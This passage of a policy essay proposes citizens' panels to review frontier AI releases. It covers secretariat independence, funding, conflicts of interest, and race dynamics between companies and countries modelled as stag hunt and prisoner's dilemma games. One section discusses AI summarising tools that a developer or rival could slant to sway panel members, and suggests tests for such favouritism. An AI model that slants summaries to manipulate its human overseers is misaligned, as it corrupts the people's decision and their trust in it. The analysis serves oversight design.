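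A developer could also use a panel's approval in its advertising. The panel's founding documents should forbid the company from calling a model safe because the panel approved it, and should set a deadline for the company to answer each recommendation. Executives could still mention the panel favourably in interviews.

### The question, the timetable and the report

If a developer asks a panel which safeguards should accompany the release of its new model, it leaves out the option of not releasing the model. Members should therefore have the right to reword the question and to add "do not release" to the options. Panels in East Belgium can settle the wording of their own questions. However, members brought together to discuss hacking might use this right to talk about data centres or jobs instead. To limit this, a law or contract could fix the central question and let members add to it by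 a two-thirds vote.

A company could also send thousands of pages on the evening before a hearing, so the review period should start only when the secretariat confirms that the file is complete. But a secretariat that wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more documents. It should therefore have to list everything missing within two days and accept the file once the company has supplied those items.

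Control over publication matters because most people will hear about the panel's work secondhand. The panel should publish its own report on a fixed date, alongside the company's reply. The company should see the draft only to correct errors and identify secrets. Even then, a developer with a billion users can publicize its side far more widely than a panel of 100 people can through a website.

### The secretariat and the witnesses

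Few organisations know how to run a large deliberation about AI, and the companies are their repeat customers. Stanford's lab has worked on several Meta forums and leads the industry-wide one. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, designed and ran the 2023 forum, which Meta sponsored. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic on its principles and with OpenAI on public input. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* then announced that it was joining the industry-wide forum. There is no sign that any of these organisations has softened a result to please a client, but one that embarrasses a company might not get the next contract.

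A release panel's secretariat should have a contract of, say, five years that the developer can neither end nor renew. Its staff should take no work from any developer during that time or for two years afterwards. The panel's members should be able to dismiss the secretariat's director, since a director whom nobody can dismiss could steer the panel as easily as a company could. The main weakness of these rules is that they would exclude some of the most experienced people, at least until they give up their other clients.

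The choice of experts is just as important, because members' views may change more while they learn than while they talk. For the industry-wide forum, academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also answered participants' questions in the live sessions. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but a checker who missed a gap in the briefing would probably have missed it again when answering questions.

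Members could fill some of these gaps if they had the right to call their own witnesses, with a third of the hearing time and a budget to pay for them. Witnesses who know frontier models well and have no ties to a developer are hard to find, because many of the people with that knowledge work for one, used to, or still own its shares. Witnesses should state these interests at the start. Former employees would also need a written release from any promise not to speak, at least for closed sessions. A company is unlikely to offer one unless the law or its agreement with the panel requires it.

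### Who pays, and who can end the panel

Meta can end its Community Forums by not holding another. A release panel needs more protection, and the usual suggestion is an endowed trust, which funds the panel with money the company can't take back. Meta's Oversight Board has had such a trust since 2019. Meta initially put in $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. The board's members are experts and public figures rather than people chosen by lottery, but it is the best available test of whether an endowment can protect a body from the company that created it.

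The board has overruled Meta on many individual posts, and Rose calls it "a vital proof of concept". But the endowment did not give the board control over information or over Meta's rules. In 2021, when the board reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump, it asked the company 46 questions, and Meta refused to answer seven. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and without following its regular procedure.

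If a panel could block a release but had no say over the safety framework, the company could obey every ruling and then raise the capability threshold so that its next model never reached the panel. Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board and the trustees who manage the board's money, but an AI developer should not make either of these appointments for its panel.

An endowment also has to be big enough. If a release panel's secretariat, evaluators and hearings cost $20 million a year, a fund that spends 4% of its value each year would need $500 million, which is about 2.5% of what one Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth at the offer price. The company should pay in cash, because an endowment of its own shares would give the panel the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation.

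A levy on all developers would make the panel less dependent on any one of them. A public body could collect a small share of their revenue and pass it to the panel under a five-year budget, but politicians could then cut off the money. Denmark's Board of Technology, which parliament set up in the 1980s, ran some of the first panels at which lay people questioned experts about new technology. The state withdrew its funding in 2012, and the board survived only by becoming an independent foundation.

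The developers could collect the money themselves, and they are already setting up a body that might do so. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to coordinate incident reports and tests before deployment. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers fund to regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody would oversee the developers' body, whereas a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the brokers' body. A panel inside the developers' body would be better protected from retaliation by any one company, but all its funders would want quick releases.

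The most secure arrangement is probably a levy for running costs and a smaller endowment that could fund the panel for two years if the levy stopped. Anyone who wants to close the panel should have to give two years' notice and let it finish any case it has begun. These protections don't help if the company keeps paying but stops sending models to the panel, so crossing the threshold has to open a case automatically.

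### Members' investments, jobs and contacts

Members would already have to stop trading shares in developers while they serve. Banning them from holding such shares would be harder because many Americans own a little of every large company through a pension fund. Excluding everyone who does would leave too few middle-aged and middle-income people on the panel.

US rules for federal officials offer a workable compromise. Officials can take part in a decision that affects a listed company if they own no more than $15,000 of the affected shares, and holdings in diversified funds don't count. Suppose a panel member has $100,000 in a fund with 5% of its money in one developer. If the panel's decision cut that developer's share price by 10%, she would lose $500, about half of the $1,050 she would earn for 35 hours on the case at $30 an hour. Few people would approve a dangerous model to save $500.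 The rule would work less well for a retired member with $2 million in the same fund, who would lose $10,000.

A company could also reward a member after the case is over. US law bars officials who award a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the winner for a year afterward. A panel could bar its members, its staff and the experts who brief it from taking pay from the developer, its rivals or its main investors for two years. But the company could still hire a member's daughter or donate to a charity she runs, and a long list of forbidden employers would discourage software engineers from serving. The ban would matter most for the staff and experts, because a developer is much more likely to want to hire them than a panel member who is a nurse or a bus driver.

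Courts treat private attempts to influence a juror as a crime, and a law could protect panel members in the same way. During a case, the company should communicate with members only through the secretariat, which would publish a list of every contact. Members would have to report any approach. A fine based on the company's revenue would be a better penalty than extra days on hold, because a rival could extend the hold by sending someone to pose as the company's lobbyist.

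No such rule can prevent persuasion aimed at the general public. A developer may buy advertisements about the diseases its model will help cure, and the US Constitution protects most speech of that kind. Drawing the panel's members from a reserve on the first day of a hold would help a little, but the company could still advertise that week.

### Governments and campaigners

The obvious alternative is for a public authority to convene the panel instead of the company, which can work well at the local level. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lottery spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county had the power to act on them, and a county has little stake in how soon a developer releases a model.

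National governments care a great deal about whether models are delayed. Austin recounts that in September 2026 President Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the same companies, said that the United States had to win the race. Trump then appointed the commission's chairman to the task force that manages the government's dealings with the companies. A panel convened by this administration would have to defy it to delay a model.

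A government might equally want a panel to be strict. It could use a hold to punish a developer that had refused a military contract or criticised the president, and the panel's apparent neutrality would make the punishment look respectable. The capability threshold should therefore apply to every company, and no minister should be able to choose whose model goes before the panel.

Companies can also influence a process that a public body runs. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed forums on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not hear what the executives claimed. The resulting report stressed funding and, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, contained little about guardrails. They partly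 blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills. That is hard to establish, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, but a public record would have let critics answer the executives.

Dividing the convener's job is one way to protect the panel. An audit office could run the lottery, a cross-party committee could approve five years of funding at once, and the panel's members could choose the secretariat. A government that wanted to control the panel would then have to influence all three. However, three bodies take longer to agree than one, and a determined majority in the legislature could still abolish the arrangement.

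Campaigners often care more about the outcome than anyone else involved, and their influence is easy to overlook because they lack government power. One Project proposes its global assembly as part of a programme in which the public would also share AI's wealth and own governing stakes in the largest companies. If it wrote the remit, members might be asked how to redistribute the profits without first being asked whether to. A developer could also reasonably doubt that a campaign called Pull the Plug would organise a neutral hearing.

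France's climate convention had a milder version of this problem. Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired its organising committee, also ran the European Climate Foundation, which funds climate campaigns. She had helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement and knew the subject very well. People who disliked the convention's proposals could use her two roles to dismiss them, although the roles do not show that she steered the members.

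Campaigners should follow the same rules as the company. They should declare who funds them, particularly if the money comes from a rival developer, and contact panel members only through the secretariat. The company and its critics should both have to approve the briefing materials. Either side could abuse that right by objecting to every page, so any passage still in dispute after a week should go to the members in two versions, each labelled with the side that wrote it.

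### AI tools inside the panel

Organisers increasingly use AI to moderate discussions, translate, transcribe and summarise. The industry-wide forum ran on a platform from another Stanford team, whose software guides the conversation and gives people turns to speak. These tools save money and could be very useful to a panel with 14 days to read a large file. But the best tools may come from the company under review or a rival that would gain from a delay.

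OpenAI's 2025 exercise shows how a summary can go wrong without anyone intending it. Its researchers had a person and a model separately turn participants' comments into proposed changes. In one conversation, the person realised that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI also warned that the results could change with the model used for ranking. A panel that relied on a single summary might never learn that another tool would have emphasised different points.

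A deliberately slanted tool could do much more harm than an ordinary one, because conversational AI can change people's opinions. Ordinary AI moderators and summarisers might not sway a panel, since they aren't normally designed to persuade anyone, but a supplier who wanted to sway one might well be able to.

Even a slightly slanted summary could decide a close case. Suppose the public is evenly split over a release and organisers draw 100 members purely at random. The chance of a majority for release is 46%. If the summary persuaded one in ten opponents, the expected split would be 55 to 45, and the chance of a majority would rise to 82%. Five changed minds in a group of 100 would not stand out, because members are expected to change their minds during deliberation.

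The simplest safeguard is to bar the developer under review from supplying any of the tools. The secretariat could instead run an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own computers, so that no company could alter it during a case or see what members typed. But other AI companies make these models, and some compete with the developer. The secretariat could have two models from different companies summarise the same evidence, and ask a person to explain any differences between the summaries to the members.

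The secretariat could also test a tool for favouritism by having it summarise the same evaluation report twice, once with the developer's real name and once with a competitor's. If one summary was more favourable because of the name, the secretariat should not use the tool. The test would miss favouritism if the model recognised the developer from technical details, or if it favoured the whole industry.

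Using AI for transcription carries less risk than some other jobs because transcripts are easy to check against a recording, at least in widely spoken languages. One of OpenAI's grant teams had trouble transcribing Tagalog and other Philippine languages, so a global panel would still need human interpreters. Each claim in a summary should link to the page it came from so that members can check it. AI should not draft the panel's decision. Another grant team found that the public still trusted an AI-assisted process when experts edited the text or people held a final vote. But some participants across the programme were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when organisers used AI.

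The tools on members' own phones are the hardest to control. A member who goes home on Saturday evening and asks ChatGPT to explain an evaluator's report on OpenAI is, in effect, getting a private briefing from the company under review. The secretariat can ask members not to do this, as judges ask jurors not to look up a case, but some will do it anyway. The secretariat would do better to provide a good tool of its own and have someone on call until late in the evening. Members could then bring whatever a chatbot had told them to the Sunday session, where the evaluators could respond in front of everyone.

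## Competition between companies and between countries

A panel could be fully independent of a developer and still fail because of the developer's rivals. While one company waits for its panel's decision, competitors without a panel can release models and take its customers. The company may then drop the panel, much as Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026. If it keeps the panel and falls behind, the most capable models will come from companies that never accepted one. This objection is more serious because the companies most willing to accept a panel are probably the more careful ones.

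Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The illustrative 14-day hold is a third as long, and it would delay only a release and some tests while staff carried on with other work. One hold is therefore unlikely to push a company out of the leading group, but several a year might, if customers began to prefer suppliers with reliable launch dates.

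If a panel held back one company's model, less careful rivals would gain customers, money and influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. But the hold would not make the rivals' models more dangerous, and they would probably have released them anyway, so the claim that a panel would move the frontier to less careful companies is only partly right. The hold would also protect people less if a rival already sold a model with the same abilities, because criminals could use that one. A single company's panel therefore does the most good when the company is ahead, although the company could then lose its lead by holding a model back.

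A company might benefit from being the first to set up a citizens' panel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Panels could spread this way if engineers cared about them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes Amodei's approach but worries that applicants may praise a practice only to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by staying at the front, when it could set a good example from second place.

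### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang reply that the companies could slow down together if they trusted one another. They describe a race between the companies inside a race between the United States and China. The race between the countries gives the companies their best excuse, because American companies and officials argue that binding rules would let China win.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Everyone would prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a company or country gets by racing alone.

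If this is right, the companies will slow down without being forced to, as long as they have good reason to trust one another. Landemore and Tang's assembly is meant to give them that reason.

A game with two companies and invented payoffs shows how much trust this takes.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company paces | 4 each | 0 for the company, 3 for the rival |
| The company races | 3 for the company, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

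Let *p* be the chance that the rival paces. The company can expect 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Pacing is at least as good as racing if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pace will therefore race, even though both companies would be better off if both paced.

This is harder with more companies. Suppose a company has four rivals and benefits from pacing only if none of them races. If each rival has a 90% chance of pacing, independently of the others, the chance that all four pace is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds needed. A witness who raised each rival's chance to 95% would raise the chance that all four pace to about 81%, so a small gain in trust could change what every company does.

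Now suppose a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing then brings 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing, whatever the value of *p*. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance alone can't help the companies, because even one that was certain its rival would pace would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

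Two measures could discourage racing, and both change the payoffs as well as the companies' beliefs. The first is for a government to punish racing. A penalty worth more than 2 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. The second is to catch a racer quickly. Suppose evaluators report a company a third of the way through the period, and its rival then starts racing too. The company that broke the agreement gets 5 for a third of the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 3. Its rival gets 0 and then 2, an average of about 1.3. Pacing is then at least as good as racing if the chance that the rival paces is at least 40%.

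A company that has promised to limit its pace only while its rivals do has an interest in claiming that they have stopped doing so. A panel could help by hearing the evaluators' evidence and deciding whether a rival had broken the agreement. But quick detection helps only if the company that kept its promise can catch up, which it can't do if a short head start gives a permanent lead.

### Which game is real

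Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Players in a stag hunt would endorse a slowdown, but so would players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each of them would like the others to slow down. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. The employees' appeal is better evidence that many people inside the companies want restraint, but most of them don't decide what their employer does.

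Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, without waiting for a rival to delay too. This suggests that Anthropic did not think racing alone was worth much more than pacing, at least for six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also had its own reasons to wait, such as making the model harder to steal.

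Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models after promising to pace themselves. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Outsiders can't tell from launches alone who is racing, because a company can launch a model it finished months ago while slowing down work on the next one. A better test will be whether Anthropic's rivals speed up, slow down or carry on as before now that they know about its delay.

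The answer depends mostly on how long a lead lasts. The lead in Epoch AI's index changes hands about every seven weeks, so a company that raced ahead could not expect to stay there for long. This favours the stag hunt. But companies increasingly use their models to build better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If the company with the best model could use it to improve faster than anyone else, its lead would grow, and racing alone would be worth much more than 3. Amodei wrote in September that this process had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. Rules that limit it would therefore reduce the reward for racing as well as allow more time for safety work.

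Leading politicians talk as if only one country can win. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Senator Tim Scott said much the same in his opening statement at a hearing in December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Leavy sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). If both governments believe this, they are in a prisoner's dilemma whether or not the belief is true.

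Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted more than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military control, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control it. A country gains little from winning the race if it then loses control of its models. This is a good argument for a lower payoff from racing alone, but it can change what the governments do only if they accept it.

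Landemore and Tang's reply also depends on reliable checking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators without government power behind them would stay independent. He says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts. A panel that chose and paid the evaluators would reduce the danger, but it couldn't detect a secret training run by itself, and if the evaluators missed one, the panel would give the public false assurance.

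The Chinese government has even less reason to believe an assembly that Western academics and foundations organised. Adding Chinese members might help, but US officials would suspect that the Chinese government had vetted them. Each government would probably trust its own inspectors more than any assembly. An assembly therefore seems more likely to work as a witness among American companies than between the two countries, because the companies share a legal system and already admit some of the same evaluators.

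### One company, one country or the world

A panel's effect on competition depends on how many developers it covers.

| Scope | Rival developers | Open-weight models | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's panel | They can race unless they adopt panels too | Covers only the company's own | No control over Chinese developers |
| National panel over all developers | One rule for everyone in the country | Can stop domestic developers publishing dangerous ones, but not foreign developers | No control over development in China, and a delay may use up some of the national lead |
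| International panel | One rule in every participating country | Can stop publication in those countries, but can't recall models people have downloaded | Covers China only if Beijing agrees |

A single company can set up its own panel without a new law. The panel's rules could also account for competition. For example, the panel could end a hold on a release early if a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, since waiting would then protect few people. Evaluators would have to confirm that the two models were equivalent, because a company could otherwise escape a hold by claiming that a rival had gone first.

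A national panel with statutory power would deal much better with competition between domestic companies. In the two-company game, it would act as a penalty on racing, so the companies would not have to trust each other. One Project calls a single process for setting rules across all AI companies "the only exit from the race to the bottom", but says that any binding standard would help. Competition is therefore a good reason to have a common rule, but a regulator could write that rule without a panel.

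A panel might make a common rule easier to trust. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, attacked Amodei's plan for covering the control of AI at length without addressing control of the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that the biggest developers would write the rules to suit themselves. A panel that set the acceptable level of risk would limit both the officials and the companies, provided it met the previous section's requirements for independence.

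#### How far China and open-weight models trail

Amodei estimates that American developers are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones most of the time. He favours strict controls on selling chips to China, so he has a stake in how people see that lead, but few people are better placed to estimate it. If a release hold set the leading American developer back by the hold's full length, a 14-day hold would use up 4% to 8% of the lead, and a hold of 60 to 90 days would use up 16% to 49%. The actual setback should be smaller, because the developer could keep training its next model during the hold.

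The United States has a more comfortable lead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. This estimate is a useful answer to the claim that any regulation hands the lead to China, but it is less useful for judging a long delay, because a developer barred from training for months can't recover that time with a larger data centre.

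Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the six to 12 months are also a rough guide to how long a dangerous ability stays out of public reach. If a national panel held back an American model, criminals would still get that ability eventually, but hospitals and software companies might have most of a year to fix the weaknesses the model could find. Because the delay would achieve little if nobody fixed anything, the panel should say what it expects people to do with the time.

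Slowing American developers might also slow foreign ones. In *America First*, mtslive argues that this is plausible for open-weight models, but acknowledges that the argument is speculative. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, the American lead would shrink more slowly than the calculation above suggests. The post also notes that American companies could release models more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would preserve the lead but leave the most capable models in use inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

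#### What an international panel would need

One Project says that its global assembly would not need China, because a few democratic countries control the supply of advanced chips and could enforce its rules. It compares this to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, which did not need Soviet agreement on every point. However, the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, so the comparison is little evidence of how a body would work without one of the two main powers.

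Control over chips also has gaps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the December hearing that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. He said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Scott also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even so, Anthropic argued in May that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid wasting it. An assembly of democratic countries could probably slow Chinese developers but could not make them follow its rules.

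An agreement that includes China would solve more of the problem. Pause AI, a campaign group quoted by Astral Codex Ten, wants a treaty that pauses development in every country and thinks China should welcome one with good enforcement. Beijing has so far shown little sign of welcoming one. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since the plan combined an appeal for cooperation with continued limits on China's access to chips. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes one small step, a hotline through which the two governments will report AI incidents to each other.

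### Positions on pacing in late 2026

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and in September he said that developers in democracies could slow down only as far as the American lead over China allowed. Anthropic is now testing a rule that for 14 days, a new model that advances the frontier may not be used in work on making its successors more capable. Amodei wants a law that would apply this restriction to all frontier developers, lengthen it to 60 to 90 days, and let an agency prolong it. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would also let the authorities block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release.

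Citizens have only a vague role in Amodei's proposals. In his September essay he wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But the five principles he proposed in November give the decisions to public agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators. The South Korean panel needed only 33 days, so a standing citizens' panel could meet during a 60-day wait without lengthening it. The panel could then advise the agency on whether to extend the wait, or decide this itself if the law allowed.

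Altman said in September that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, and that it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He later stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Specialists would have to work out how to measure that. Where to set the limits is a question about risk that the whole public has an interest in, and a citizens' panel could help to answer it.

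Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both signed the White House accord in September, but it does not provide for a panel or commit either man to a slower pace. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Huang has also opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Huang's company gains from selling more chips to everyone.

The Trump administration rejects a government-imposed slowdown. Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated and has encouraged "self-policing". Eunews reports that his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. In the two-company game, a company that slows down alone can end up with nothing, so Sacks's answer leaves the companies with the problem that Amodei had asked the government to help solve.

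Britain has the most ambitious diplomatic plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press. The G20 includes the United States and China. In the same week, King Charles hosted representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at the launch of ten principles for responsible AI, which say that humans must always control the technology. Burnham's plan, as he described it to the committee, relies on governments, and the principles came out of meetings between the king and AI leaders.

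None of these people appears to have proposed giving a randomly selected panel any authority over the pace of AI. The British government could still convene one before the summit, which is almost a year away. South Korea needed only three months. Panels in several G20 countries could consider the same question, such as what evidence a developer should have to show before it trains a more dangerous model. Any points of agreement would give negotiators a proposal that no company or government had written. Even where the American and Chinese panels disagreed, leaders would learn whether the public in each country wanted the race as much as its government did.
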